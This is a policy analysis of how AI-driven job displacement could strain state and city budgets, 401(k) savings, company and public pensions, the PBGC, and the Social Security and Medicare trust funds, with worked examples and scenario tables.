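Local governments raised about 60 percent of their revenue themselves in 2007, and property tax supplied about three-quarters of their tax revenue. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 to measure how Chinese competition with local factories affected these revenues. To separate the effects of China's growth from those of changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict which places would face the most competition.

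The results measure the effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, roughly the gap between a heavily exposed place and a lightly exposed one. All the effects are relative to less exposed places.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5 percent |
| Median home value | −5.4 percent |
| Revenue that local governments raised themselves, per person | −2.9 percent |
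| Spending on public welfare | −7.7 percent |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8 percent |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4 percent |
| Spending on education | −0.9 percent |
| Spending on police and fire services | No change |
| Property crime | +3.5 percent |

The largest percentage cuts fell on services for poor households, even as their number grew. The number of students per teacher also rose. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, found that the original results generally held up. They also found that much of the spending cut fell on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and that exposed governments ran down more of their cash and investments. Towns may have kept schools and police going by putting off repairs and spending their savings.

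Detroit shows how far the process can go. Between about 1950 and 2011, the city went from nearly 300,000 manufacturing jobs to fewer than 30,000, and its population fell from 1.85 million to about 700,000. It raised tax rates to the state's legal limits, which gave people who could afford to move another reason to leave. Income tax revenue fell by about 30 percent in the decade after 2002, and Michigan, itself short of money, cut its aid to the city by nearly half. By 2013 about 40 percent of the streetlights didn't work. In July that year Detroit filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $18 billion, including large sums for retired employees. The decline took some sixty years, and heavy borrowing hid the problem in the final years.

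If AI eliminated jobs by occupation rather than by region, it would probably cause few local crises like Detroit's, but it would weaken the state aid that towns normally get. States supply about 85 percent of the aid that local governments receive, and Feler and Senses found that this aid fell when the rest of the state was also exposed to Chinese competition. A state can support one struggling town by taxing the others. If bookkeepers and receptionists lost their jobs in every town at once, the state would have less to share with all of them, and only the federal government could make up the difference.

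### Whether profits and share gains would fill the gap

If AI raises profits and share prices, states that tax those gains might collect more even as wages fall. California offers the best evidence. The Legislative Analyst estimated in May that the state's income tax revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in three years, largely because of an AI-driven stock boom. According to CalMatters (2026), stock pay at some of the state's biggest technology companies accounted for about 10 percent of income tax withheld in 2025, while technology employment was declining.

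However, the gains go to the states where the owners live, which may not be the states that lose the jobs. Suppose the payroll manager worked in California, where a single person earning $96,000 owes about $4,700 in state income tax. The employer replaces the manager with software and makes $100,000 more in profit a year. California taxes corporate profits at 8.84 percent, but only on a share equal to the share of the company's sales made in the state. If that share is 12 percent, the state collects about $1,100.

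The share price should rise too. If investors value the company at 20 times its after-tax profit, an extra $75,000 a year adds $1.5 million to its value. Pension funds, retirement accounts and foreigners hold most American shares, so suppose that Californians own 4 percent of the company in accounts the state can tax. They gain $60,000, and at a rate of 10 percent the state collects about $6,000 when they sell. That one-time revenue covers less than two years of the $3,600 the state loses annually on wages and profits combined.

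California's budget looks much better if the software company is based there, because its engineers and founders would pay California tax on money that employers all over the country used to spend on wages. California could collect more tax overall while Ohio or Illinois lost income tax and gained almost nothing.

Simulations support the same conclusion. The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) adapts scenarios from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics and adds a harsher one. For each scenario, it estimates how much city revenue from income, business, sales and property-sale taxes would differ from a baseline in which AI spreads gradually.

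| Scenario and the office's probability | US private-sector jobs lost | Wall Street profits | City revenue lost by fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Falls Flat, 25 percent | 3.3 million, regained by the end of 2028 | Well below baseline | About $9 billion |
| Job Replacement, 20 percent | 1.4 million | Above baseline | About $5.5 billion |
| AI Shockwave, 5 percent | 5.4 million | Below baseline | About $14 billion |

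In the Job Replacement scenario, high profits keep business tax revenue up, but this doesn't make up for the fall in personal income tax. New York City collects more from finance than almost any other city, so if high profits don't close the gap there, they probably won't in most places. The harshest scenario has only about half the job losses of the recession-speed case. The city's main reserves hold $7.2 billion, roughly half of what it would need.

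*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) simulates AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce, as in the fast case. It concludes that taxes on higher corporate profits would not fully replace lost federal taxes on labour unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly.

Relying on share gains also exposes a state to a crash. The richest 1 percent of Californians pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) describes the AI boom as a likely speculative bubble. It projects annual deficits above $30 billion if share prices crash in 2027, more than the state's reserves and borrowing could cover. Even without a crash, the deficit could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29. According to Yu's *Becerra faces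 $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026), closing that gap would require undoing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or a new tax larger than the 10 to 12 percent rates on top earners that voters have just made permanent.

Florida, by contrast, has no personal income tax and raises about three-quarters of its general revenue from sales tax. If the payroll manager lived there and cut taxable purchases from $30,000 to $18,000 a year, the state would lose $720 at its 6 percent rate, compared with $4,700 of income tax in California. Florida would also gain little from rising share prices, apart from sales tax on what shareholders spent. Its unemployment benefits are short, so laid-off workers would cut their spending sooner.

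Sales taxes also miss much of what replaces workers, because many states don't tax software that businesses use over the internet. In May 2026 California's governor proposed extending the state's sales tax to standard software of this kind, which would raise about $900 million for the general fund in 2027–28.

### Office towers and city taxes

Office values can fall much faster than rents because a building's running costs are mostly fixed. Suppose a tower has a million square feet leased at $60 per square foot a year and costs $30 million a year to run. Its owner earns $30 million a year, and a buyer who wants a 6 percent return would pay $500 million. If tenants give up a tenth of the space and rents fall by a tenth, rent income drops to $48.6 million and profit to $18.6 million. At the same 6 percent return, the tower is worth $310 million, 38 percent less than before.

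City revenue would fall slowly, because office leases often last ten years and New York phases in most changes to commercial assessments over five years. Many places, including Boston, can also keep total property tax revenue steady by raising rates as values fall. This shifts taxes from office landlords to homeowners, some of whom may have lost jobs in those offices.

The office market showed no such trouble in 2026. Manhattan landlords signed new leases for nearly 31 million square feet in 2025, 32 percent more than in 2024, and the New York City Comptroller reports that AI firms are among those looking for space. Office values would therefore be a late sign of displacement. However, a wave of layoffs could reduce revenue from taxes on property sales within months, because buyers would wait for prices to settle.

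### Paid leave and disability funds

More than a dozen states run insurance that replaces part of a worker's pay during illness or after a birth, and most finance it with a payroll tax. California's workers paid 1.3 percent of their wages in 2026. These funds are among the sturdier public programmes because states can reset the rate every year. If California lost a tenth of its taxable wages and claims stayed the same, a rate of 1.44 percent would cover the cost. Someone who earns $60,000 would pay $87 more a year.

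Claims would probably rise, since some people with health problems keep working until they lose their jobs. Washington State's paid family and medical leave fund nearly ran out in 2022, two years after it began paying benefits, because more people claimed than the state had expected. The legislature set aside money from the general budget, and the tax rate has risen from 0.4 percent in 2021 to 1.13 percent.

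Under the program's rules, displaced workers lose this insurance after a delay. California bases disability benefits on wages from roughly 5 to 18 months before the claim, and it covers unemployed people who are looking for work. If the payroll manager had worked there until September 2026, a serious illness that began in December 2027 could still qualify for benefits, but one that began in January 2028 would not.

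### A sample budget at each speed

A hypothetical state has 3.6 million payroll jobs, a general fund of $30 billion and the national revenue mix. It collects $13.3 billion in income tax and $8.9 billion in sales tax. Its savings are $3.9 billion, or 13 percent of its budget, which is about the median share for states.

The first estimate assumes that profits and share prices hold up. Income tax falls by 1 percent for each 1 percent of jobs lost, and sales tax by half as much, because households keep spending from savings and benefits. The second assumes that tax revenue falls as steeply as it did after 2008, when states lost about 10 percent of their tax revenue and the country lost 6 percent of its jobs. Both estimates add 0.8 Medicaid enrollees for each lost job, close to the ratio after 2007, with each enrollee costing the state an average of $1,500 a year.

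| Case | Yearly gap, profits hold up | Reserves last | Yearly gap, as after 2008 | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $0.4 billion after ten years | Not needed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Recession-speed | $1.3 billion after two years | Nearly four years | $3.3 billion | About 26 months |
| Fast | $2.2 billion after one year | About 27 months | $5.4 billion | About 15 months |

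In the slow case, ordinary revenue growth of 2 or 3 percent a year would cover the gap many times over. In the recession-speed case, the gap would be less than half as large if profits held up, because much of the damage after 2008 came from falling profits, share prices and consumer spending. AI displacement in a growing economy would therefore hurt most state budgets less than a recession with the same job losses.

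These figures leave out the new SNAP costs. If the state issues $2 billion in benefits a year and has a 9 percent error rate, it would owe 10 percent of those benefits, or $200 million a year, before any layoffs. If enrollment rose by half, it would owe $300 million.

The fast case with a stock crash would be the worst of these outcomes. Universities and prisons together receive about 15 percent of the general fund, or $4.5 billion, so closing both would not fill the $5.4 billion gap. Cuts would also begin well before reserves ran out, because the legislature would have to balance each new budget and some states limit withdrawals. California, for example, can generally withdraw only half of its main reserve in the first year of a budget emergency.

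## Retirement accounts and company pensions

A layoff starts to reduce a worker's future retirement income in the same month that it reduces state tax revenue, but the worker may not notice the loss for fifteen years or more. The loss depends on the employer's type of retirement plan.

A 401(k) is worth whatever its investments are worth, with no promised income. An employer with a traditional pension promises workers an income, usually a percentage of pay multiplied by years of service, and has to set aside enough assets to pay it. Private employers have mostly abandoned these pensions. About 27 percent of private-sector workers had one through a single-employer plan in 1975, compared with about 5 percent in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Retirement Plans* (November 2026).

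### What a layoff does to a 401(k)

Contributions to workplace retirement accounts stop with the last pay cheque. Workers and employers together put in an average of 12.1 percent of pay in 2025, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), which covers nearly 5 million people whose accounts the company administers. For the payroll manager on $96,000, that would be about $11,600 a year.

The worker may also forfeit money already in the account. Employer matching contributions often vest, or become the worker's property, over several years. About half of Vanguard's plans vest them at once, but 22 percent take five or six years. Someone who leaves after three years on a five-year schedule typically keeps 60 percent of the match. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) proposes that employers cut the wait to three to six months.

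If an employer lays off more than about 20 percent of a plan's members in a year, the Internal Revenue Service generally presumes that the employer has partly ended the plan, and the affected workers keep the company's whole match. A company that replaces a few clerks a year with software is less likely to reach that threshold.

Many workers have also borrowed from their own accounts. Federal rules let them borrow up to half the balance, to a maximum of $50,000, and they repay the loan through payroll deductions. At the end of 2025, 13 percent of Vanguard's participants had such a loan, averaging about $11,000. The deductions end with the job, and in many plans the whole debt then comes due.

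*Borrowing from the Future* (Lu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 900,000 participants in 882 plans from July 2004 to June 2009. Borrowers repaid about 90 percent of loans, but 86 percent of people who left a job with a loan outstanding defaulted. The unpaid balance then counts as a withdrawal, so the worker owes income tax on it and usually a 10 percent penalty if under 59½. Default rates stayed about the same during the financial crisis.

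The 86 percent figure mixes people who quit for another job with people who lost theirs, who probably had less cash for repayment. The rules have since become more generous. Departing workers can now avoid the tax by putting the amount they still owe into another retirement account before that year's tax return is due. Nearly half of Vanguard's plans let former employees keep repaying in instalments, whereas only about a tenth of employers in the earlier study did. Neither change helps much if the borrower has no income.

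Cash-outs take far more money out of retirement accounts than loan defaults do. Lu and colleagues estimated loan defaults at $5 billion a year in their 2017 paper, down from $6 billion in an earlier version. The Government Accountability Office estimated that people changing jobs cashed out $74 billion in 2006. Among Vanguard participants who left an employer in 2025, 28 percent took the cash. Most of them had small accounts, so they withdrew only about 5 percent of the money that departing participants could have taken. About four in ten people with $5,000 to $10,000 cashed out at least part of it, compared with roughly one in ten of those with $100,000 to $250,000.

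Those figures include people who retired or moved straight to another job, so they probably understate early withdrawals by the long-term unemployed. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that early withdrawals from all retirement accounts equal 30 to 45 percent of yearly contributions, depending on the economy.

People who still have jobs are also withdrawing more. In 2025, 6 percent of Vanguard participants took a hardship withdrawal, up from 2 percent in 2021. The median amount was $1,900, and 46 percent of those who took one took another that year. The most common reasons were to prevent an eviction or foreclosure (36 percent) and to pay medical bills (31 percent). Some of the increase reflects easier access, since a 2018 law ended the requirement to take a plan loan first. In plans that required documents, 2.5 percent of participants made a withdrawal, compared with 8.5 percent in plans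 that let participants certify their own need.

The rate was 2 percent in finance and in professional services, 8 percent in insurance and 9 percent in transport and warehousing. Most professionals would therefore enter a wave of layoffs with their accounts intact. They would not have to prove hardship to withdraw the money, because people can normally do so once they leave an employer.

### One worker's balance at 67

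Suppose the payroll manager, aged 50, had $150,000 in the 401(k) when the job ended in September 2026. The balance includes an $11,000 outstanding loan and $11,500 in employer matching contributions from three years with the company, which are on a five-year vesting schedule. In May 2027, with savings almost gone, the manager withdraws $30,000 to keep paying the mortgage. After two years without work, the manager takes a job at $72,000 and keeps it until 67.

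The table assumes that contributions are 12.1 percent of pay whenever the manager has a job and that investments earn 4 percent a year above inflation. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

| Cause | Money missing from the account | Effect on the balance at 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested matching money | $4,600 | $9,000 |
| Loan never repaid | $11,000 | $21,400 |
| Withdrawal | $30,000 | $58,400 |
| Two years without contributions | $23,200 | $42,700 |
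| Smaller contributions for 15 years | $43,600 | $58,100 |
| **Total** | **$112,400** | **$189,600** |

The manager's balance is about $378,000, a third less than the roughly $567,000 it would have been without the layoff. More than half of the loss comes from missed contributions, which would not appear on an account statement.

The withdrawal is expensive, but it might still be sensible. After the 10 percent penalty and roughly $2,200 in federal income tax, the manager would have about $25,000, enough for nearly nine months of debt payments. If the manager found work in that time, saving the house could be worth more than $58,400 in 2043. If the manager was going to lose the house anyway, the money should have stayed in the account, because creditors generally can't take a 401(k) in bankruptcy.

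### Why the accounts don't become insolvent

A 401(k) plan owes each member exactly what is in that member's account, so withdrawals reduce the plan's assets and obligations by the same amount. The plan therefore cannot become insolvent through withdrawals, however many people lose their jobs, and there is no number of months to financial failure to calculate.

The estimates below assume that 52 to 69 percent of displaced workers have a workplace plan. The lower figure is the private-sector average, and the higher one is the average for managers, professionals and office staff. The estimates then apply Vanguard's cash-out rate and Lu and colleagues' default rate.

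| Case | Displaced workers with a workplace plan | Cash-outs | Plan loans in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.6–2.1 million over ten years | 0.4–0.6 million | About 0.2 million |
| Recession-speed | 5.2–6.9 million over two years | 1.5–1.9 million | 0.6–0.8 million |
| Fast | 8.3–11 million in a year | 2.3–3.1 million | 0.9–1.2 million |

Even the fast case would barely affect the system as a whole. The 13 percent of Vanguard participants who left an employer in 2025 held 7 percent of the assets, or about $90,000 each. If 8.3 million displaced workers had the same average balance, their accounts would hold $750 billion, about 5 percent of the more than $14 trillion in American plans of this kind. If they withdrew 5 percent of that, as Vanguard's leavers did, they would take out $38 billion. That would hardly affect stock markets, but millions of people would have much less to retire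 on.

### If AI moves share prices

Vanguard's plans hold an average of 76 percent of their assets in shares. The average participant lost 15.8 percent in 2022 and gained 19.3 percent in 2025, so one year of market returns can change a balance more than several years of contributions.

An AI boom would partly compensate displaced workers, because their accounts hold shares in the companies that benefit, but the gain would be small next to a salary. If the payroll manager had $105,000 in shares and prices rose by 30 percent, the gain would be $31,500, less than four months' pay. To get it, the manager would have to leave the money invested, which is hardest for people without an income.

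Most accounts are also much smaller than the average. At Vanguard, the average balance was $167,970 at the end of 2025 and the median was $44,115. With three-quarters of the money in shares, the same boom would add about $38,000 to the average account and $10,000 to the median one. It would also raise the price of the shares that younger workers bought later.

A stock market crash would hurt displaced workers more than anyone else with the same account. If shares fell by 58 percent, as in the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test, the median account would drop to about $25,000. People with jobs could wait for a recovery and buy shares at low prices in the meantime, but people who had to sell to pay the rent would make their losses permanent.

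### Why a pension with few workers is fragile

A pension protects workers from market losses, but a layoff can still cost them a lot. Suppose the payroll manager had instead worked for 20 years at a company whose pension pays 1.5 percent of final salary for each year of service. The layoff fixes the pension at $28,800 a year from age 65. After 15 years of 2.5 percent inflation, that would buy what $19,900 buys today. By staying until 65, the manager would have earned a pension of about $50,400 a year in today's money.

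The plan itself saves money at first, because departed workers stop earning further benefits. Trouble arises if it holds too little and the company has fewer workers producing the income to fill the gap:

**extra yearly cost per worker = (benefits owed − assets) ÷ (years allowed × active workers)**

Suppose a plan owes $2 billion and holds $1.6 billion, and the law gives the company 15 years to close the gap. Ignoring interest, the company has to contribute about $27 million a year. That is $2,700 for each of 10,000 workers, but $13,300 each if only 2,000 remain. If the plan's investments then fell by 10 percent, the company would have to contribute another $5,300 a year for each of the 2,000 workers. A competitor without retirees would pay none of this and could charge less for the same product.

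The steel industry is a rough precedent for how job losses could strain company pensions. American steel companies employed about 450,000 people in the late 1970s and about 150,000 in 2000. Bethlehem Steel began large closures in 1977 and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. By the end of 2002, its pension plan covered about 97,000 people, fewer than 15,000 of whom still worked there. The plan had about $3.5 billion in assets and owed about $7.8 billion. Its last regular filing had listed it as 84 percent funded by the measure then in use, so the shortfall was hard to see in the official figures.

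The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a government corporation that Congress created in 1974 to insure private pensions, took over Bethlehem Steel's plan. It had already taken over LTV Steel's plans in March 2002. PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC to Take National Steel Plans in 2nd Largest Claim Ever* reported the takeover of seven National Steel plans with 35,000 members. Steel companies cost the insurer more than $6 billion in 14 months, according to PLANSPONSOR, although they employed only 2 percent of the workers it covered. After the Bethlehem and National takeovers, PBGC calculated that the metals industry accounted for 58 percent of all claims in its history.

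The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) summarises the insurer's study of 500 failed plans, in which 84 percent of participants received their full pensions. The other 16 percent lost an average of 24 percent of their benefits. About 19 percent of members at Bethlehem had their pensions cut, as did 58 percent in LTV's plan for hourly workers.

Some of the losses resulted from the timing of plant closures. Many steel plans paid extra to workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed, but the insurer covers these "shutdown" benefits only if the closure comes before the plan ends. PLANSPONSOR quoted a complaint that the takeover had kept workers whose jobs would disappear as the industry restructured from getting these pensions. People who lose their jobs late in a company's decline can therefore get less than colleagues who left earlier.

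### Plans that many firms share

In a multiemployer plan, a union and many companies negotiate one pension for a trade, such as trucking or construction. Companies usually pay a set amount for each hour worked, so a drop in employment directly reduces the plan's income. When a member company goes bankrupt, the others may have to help fund its retirees' pensions.

Such a plan can take decades to fail. Suppose a plan has $1 billion, earns 6 percent a year on it, collects $50 million a year from employers and pays $100 million a year in benefits. It gains $10 million in the first year. If automation cuts hours worked by 40 percent, contributions drop to $30 million and the plan loses $10 million that year instead. Each loss leaves less money to invest, so the losses grow. If benefits stay the same, the assets run out after about 33 years. If a market crash had also cut the assets to $800 million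 at the start, they would last about 20 years.

The largest such failure involved Central States, a pension plan for members of the Teamsters union, many of them truck drivers. Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, and many of the plan's employers later closed. The plan had about four working members for each retiree in 1980. By 2015 it had nearly five members who had retired or left for each one still working, and it paid out about $3.50 for every dollar employers contributed. The delivery company UPS had paid $6.1 billion to leave the plan in 2007, which removed many of its youngest contributors. The trustees asked to cut benefits in 2015, and the Treasury refused in 2016. The trustees expected the plan to run out of money in about 2026.

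| Plan | Members | When its workforce began to shrink | When money ran short | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem Steel | 97,000 | About 1977 | 2002 | 25 |
| LTV Steel | 81,000 | Late 1970s | 2002 | About 25 |
| United Mine Workers 1974 plan | 96,000 | About 1980 | 2022–23, without federal aid | Just over 40 |
| Central States | More than 350,000 | About 1980 | About 2026, without federal aid | About 45 |

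The two steel membership figures come from PBGC's *Top 10 Firms Presenting Claims (1975-2005)*. Congress rescued the miners' plan at the end of 2019. In 2021 it created a wider programme, Special Financial Assistance, which gives troubled multiemployer plans enough money to pay full benefits through 2051. Central States received about $36 billion from this programme.

By May 2026 the insurer had approved about $78 billion in grants for 161 plans with 1.8 million members. Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 plans that had already terminated say the agency left them on a waiting list for $450 million. The grants don't have to be repaid, but they don't bring back the workers the plans have lost. If self-driving trucks eliminated the jobs of many remaining contributors, Central States could need help again before 2051.

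### What the insurer can afford

The PBGC keeps separate funds for the two kinds of plan and may not use one to support the other.

| At the end of fiscal 2025 | Single-employer plans | Multiemployer plans |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 18.4 million | 11.1 million |
| Insurer's assets | $152.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Insurer's obligations | $90.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Surplus | $62.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
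| Most it will pay | $93,477 a year at 65, for plans that end in 2026 | $12,870 a year after 30 years of work |

The single-employer fund looks very strong. The largest claim in the insurer's history, $7.3 billion for United Airlines' plans, was 14.7 percent of all claims from 1975 to 2017, according to a table from ASPPA, an association of pension professionals. Total claims in that period were therefore about $50 billion, less than the fund's present surplus, although that total understates the older claims because it is not adjusted for inflation. In the insurer's own projections, the fund did not run out within ten years in any scenario, even with a large fall in share prices and many bankruptcies.

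A surplus can disappear quickly, though. The same fund had a $9.7 billion surplus in 2000 and a deficit by 2002. Because the surplus is so large, some employers want Congress to cut their premiums, which are now $111 a year per member plus a charge for underfunded plans. A cut would weaken the fund just as AI made its future claims harder to predict.

The multiemployer fund has much less in reserve. In 2019 it owed $65.2 billion more than it held, and only the 2021 rescue kept it from insolvency. It now lasts beyond 2064 in two-thirds of the insurer's 500 projections, but in the worst one it runs out in 2039. Its guarantee is also so low that a retired driver with a $30,000 pension could lose more than half of it, and the guaranteed amount doesn't rise with inflation.

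AI would put less pressure on single-employer plans than the steel collapse did. A profitable insurance company that replaced half its claims staff would still owe their pensions, but it would have more money to pay them. An employer in financial distress can hand an underfunded plan to the PBGC, including on the legal ground that a shrinking workforce alone has made pension costs "unreasonably burdensome". A company with rising profits would struggle to prove that.

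The greater danger is to pension plans at firms that AI puts out of business, such as an outsourcing company whose clients switch to software. These failures would probably reach the insurer over several years, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. The insurer became responsible for 82 plans in fiscal 2008, 193 in 2009 and between 97 and 156 in each of the next four years.

### Which pensions cover exposed jobs

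Relatively few private-sector workers exposed to AI have a traditional pension. The surviving plans are mostly at utilities, older manufacturers and unionised firms, and at some banks and insurers. Banks and insurers employ many of the clerks and analysts whose work AI can do, but a large number of these companies no longer let workers earn new pension benefits, so a plan failure would hurt older workers and retirees more than the younger people whom AI displaced. Film and television writers and actors belong to multiemployer plans that collect a percentage of their pay, so those plans would lose income as soon as studios replaced these workers with AI.

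Companies are also moving old pensions off their books by paying insurers to take over the obligations. *Strong defined benefit funding opens a window for pension risk transfer* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that healthy funding and high interest rates had made it a good time to do this. If one of those insurers failed, retirees would depend on state guaranty funds instead of the PBGC.

Government employees hold most of the pensions in exposed office jobs. Federal law excludes their plans from federal pension insurance, so no insurance fund would cover their benefits if a plan ran out of money. State and local plans hold roughly four-fifths of what they owe and depend on contributions from workers and government budgets. If a state replaced a tenth of its staff with software, workers' contributions would fall by about a tenth while existing pensions stayed the same. The state would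 then have to pay more from a budget already weakened by layoffs elsewhere. It could also skip payments, as Illinois and New Jersey did for years, which would leave a larger gap for later taxpayers.

Public pension funds have rarely failed outright. The city of Prichard, Alabama, stopped paying its roughly 150 pensioners in September 2009, after its fund ran out of money. Detroit's bankruptcy cut most civilian pensions by 4.5 percent and ended their yearly increases. Most public funds invest heavily in shares, so rising share prices would help them, but the 2008 crash took them from about 85 percent funded to under 75 percent within a few years. An AI bust would have a similar effect, though it would affect retirees only if their government could not raise its contributions.

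## Social Security and Medicare

Social Security spends most of the payroll taxes it collects each month on that month's benefits, rather than saving the money in each worker's name as a 401(k) does. When wages stop, it loses income immediately but owes retired people as much as before. Its reserves cover the difference for now, but they were already shrinking in 2026, and displacement would use them up sooner.

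### The taxes and the funds

Workers and employers each pay 6.2 percent of wages for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). In 2026, the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's yearly wages. The Medicare tax has no cap, and single people who earn more than $200,000 pay another 0.9 percent on the excess.

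| Yearly pay | Social Security tax, worker and employer | Medicare tax, worker and employer |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $5,580 | $1,305 |
| $96,000 (the payroll manager) | $11,904 | $2,784 |
| $300,000 | $22,878 | $9,600 |

The money goes into separate trust funds, and the law doesn't let one fund spend another's reserves. These were their finances in 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Fund | Income | Cost | Reserves at year end | When the Trustees expect it to run out |
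|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors' benefits | 1,249 | 1,449 | 2,338 | Late 2032 |
| Disability benefits | 200 | 161 | 223 | Not before 2100 |
| Both Social Security funds together | 1,449 | 1,609 | 2,561 | Third quarter of 2034 |
| Medicare hospital care | 462 | 444 | 256 | Second quarter of 2033 |
| Medicare doctors and drugs | 764 | 766 | 168 | Never |

Medicare's Supplementary Medical Insurance fund can't run out because the government resets its two main sources of money every year to match expected spending. General taxes pay about three-quarters of the fund's costs, and members' premiums pay most of the rest. The fund covers more than half of Medicare's spending, so that share doesn't depend on payroll tax.

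The combined Social Security figure assumes that Congress would let the disability fund support the retirement fund, as it has before by shifting tax revenue between them. Without a new law, the relevant date is 2032, when the retirement fund alone would run out. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls this the "action-forcing date".

### What happens when the reserves run out

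Unlike state unemployment funds, Social Security's trust funds can't borrow from the federal government when they are empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) explains that once the reserves are gone, the program can pay out only what it receives. The Trustees project that payroll tax and the retirement fund's other income would then cover 78 percent of retirement benefits. Benefits would therefore drop by 22 percent without any vote in Congress, reducing a $2,000 monthly payment to $1,560.

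Munnell estimates that the pension of a typical worker who retires at 65 would drop from about 36 percent of past earnings to about 29 percent. If Congress still did nothing, the share of benefits that the fund could pay would fall to 62 percent by 2100. The law doesn't say how to divide the shortfall. The Social Security Administration might send smaller payments on time or full payments late.

If Medicare's hospital fund exhausted its reserves, patients would keep their coverage, but payments to hospitals and other providers would fall by 11 percent, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Medicare's Hospital Insurance Trust Fund Could Be Exhausted in 7 Years* (2026). Hospitals that had already lost privately insured patients because of layoffs would lose Medicare income too.

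### How much sooner displacement would empty the funds

Suppose that displacement begins in January 2027 and cuts taxable payroll, the total of wages on which the tax is due, by the same percentage as jobs. The effect on a fund is:

**reserves = projected reserves − payroll tax lost so far − interest lost on that money**

In the fast case, jobs disappear evenly over the course of 2027, so payroll is 5 percent lower on average that year and 10 percent lower from 2028. The table shows the effect on the retirement fund in billions of dollars, based on the yearly projections of the Social Security Trustees (2026) and an interest rate of 3 percent.

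| Year | Payroll tax the Trustees expect | Tax lost that year | Total lost so far, with interest | Reserves the Trustees expect | Reserves in the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,205 | 60 | 61 | 1,801 | 1,740 |
| 2028 | 1,277 | 128 | 193 | 1,487 | 1,294 |
| 2029 | 1,338 | 134 | 334 | 1,143 | 809 |
| 2030 | 1,403 | 140 | 487 | 767 | 281 |
| 2031 | 1,470 | 147 | 650 | 361 | Gone by about the end of June |

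The Trustees already expect the retirement fund to spend $406 billion more than it receives in 2031. Displacement would raise that shortfall to about $570 billion, so the fund's last $281 billion would be gone in six months.

The recession-speed case cuts payroll by 6 percent over 2027 and 2028, and the slow case cuts it by 0.2 percentage points a year.

| Fund | Trustees' date | Slow case | Recession-speed case | Fast case |
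|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors' benefits | Late 2032 | 6 weeks sooner | 10 months sooner | 16 months sooner, mid-2031 |
| Both Social Security funds together | Third quarter of 2034 | 3 months sooner | 17 months sooner | 26 months sooner, spring 2032 |
| Medicare hospital care | Second quarter of 2033 | 3 months sooner | 20 months sooner | 31 months sooner, late 2030 |

The Medicare row is a rougher estimate. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the Trustees expect a surplus of $6.2 billion in 2026 and deficits of $10.5 billion in 2027 and $44 billion in 2030. The estimate fills in the other years with a straight line, which gives the same depletion date as the Trustees' projection, and assumes that Medicare's payroll tax revenue grows as fast as Social Security's.

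In both faster cases the hospital fund would run out before the retirement fund, although the Trustees expect the retirement fund to run out first. The hospital fund's reserves cover only about half a year of costs, compared with a year and a half for the retirement fund. The hospital fund is also close to balance now, so losing a tenth of its payroll tax would roughly triple its 2028 deficit, from $22 billion to $67 billion.

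Displacement would make the eventual benefit cut larger as well as earlier. In the fast case, the retirement fund could pay only about 71 percent of benefits once its reserves ran out, so someone due $2,000 a month would get about $1,420.

These estimates assume that displaced workers earned the average wage. If all 16 million in the fast case had earned $96,000, like the payroll manager, taxable payroll would fall by about 14.5 percent and the retirement fund would be empty by about February 2031. The estimates also assume that people still working are paid what the Trustees expect, although competition from displaced workers could hold wages down and higher productivity could push them up. They also assume that nobody claims a pension or disability benefit early because of a layoff.

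### How the estimate compares with other evidence

The Trustees publish a pessimistic projection whose results happen to be close to those of the fast case. It assumes a recession in 2026–27 and slow growth afterwards. By 2030, payroll tax revenue is 10 percent below the central projection, mostly because wages grow more slowly. The retirement fund runs out in the third quarter of 2031, after which its income covers 70 percent of benefits. The combined retirement and disability funds last until the second quarter of 2032.

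In spring 2008, the Trustees expected the combined reserves to last until 2041. By 2012, after the Great Recession caused a job loss on the scale of the recession-speed case, they expected the reserves to run out eight years earlier, in 2033. In the estimate above, the same loss moves the date by only 17 months.

Much of the difference arises because depletion was 33 years away. Every dollar that Social Security failed to collect therefore also cost it decades of interest, and the Trustees lowered their assumptions about later wages too. By the early 2030s, $650 billion would cover little more than one year of the fund's shortfall.

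The Social Security Trustees' *Operations of the Combined OASI and DI Trust Funds, in Current Dollars* (2026) shows that reserves grew from $2,239 billion at the end of 2007 to $2,732 billion at the end of 2012, because the funds still earned more than $100 billion a year in interest. But income other than interest fell by 4 percent between 2008 and 2010 while costs rose by 14 percent, partly because of a 5.8 percent cost-of-living increase that followed the 2008 fuel price spike.

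By 2012, non-interest income was about 12 percent below its 2004 to 2008 trend of almost 5 percent annual growth. Employers had cut only 6 percent of jobs, but wages had also grown more slowly. The years before 2008 were a boom, so the trend overstates the loss, but the recession-speed estimate is probably still too mild. If taxable payroll fell by 12 percent instead of 6, the retirement fund would run out in mid-2031, about when it does in the fast case.

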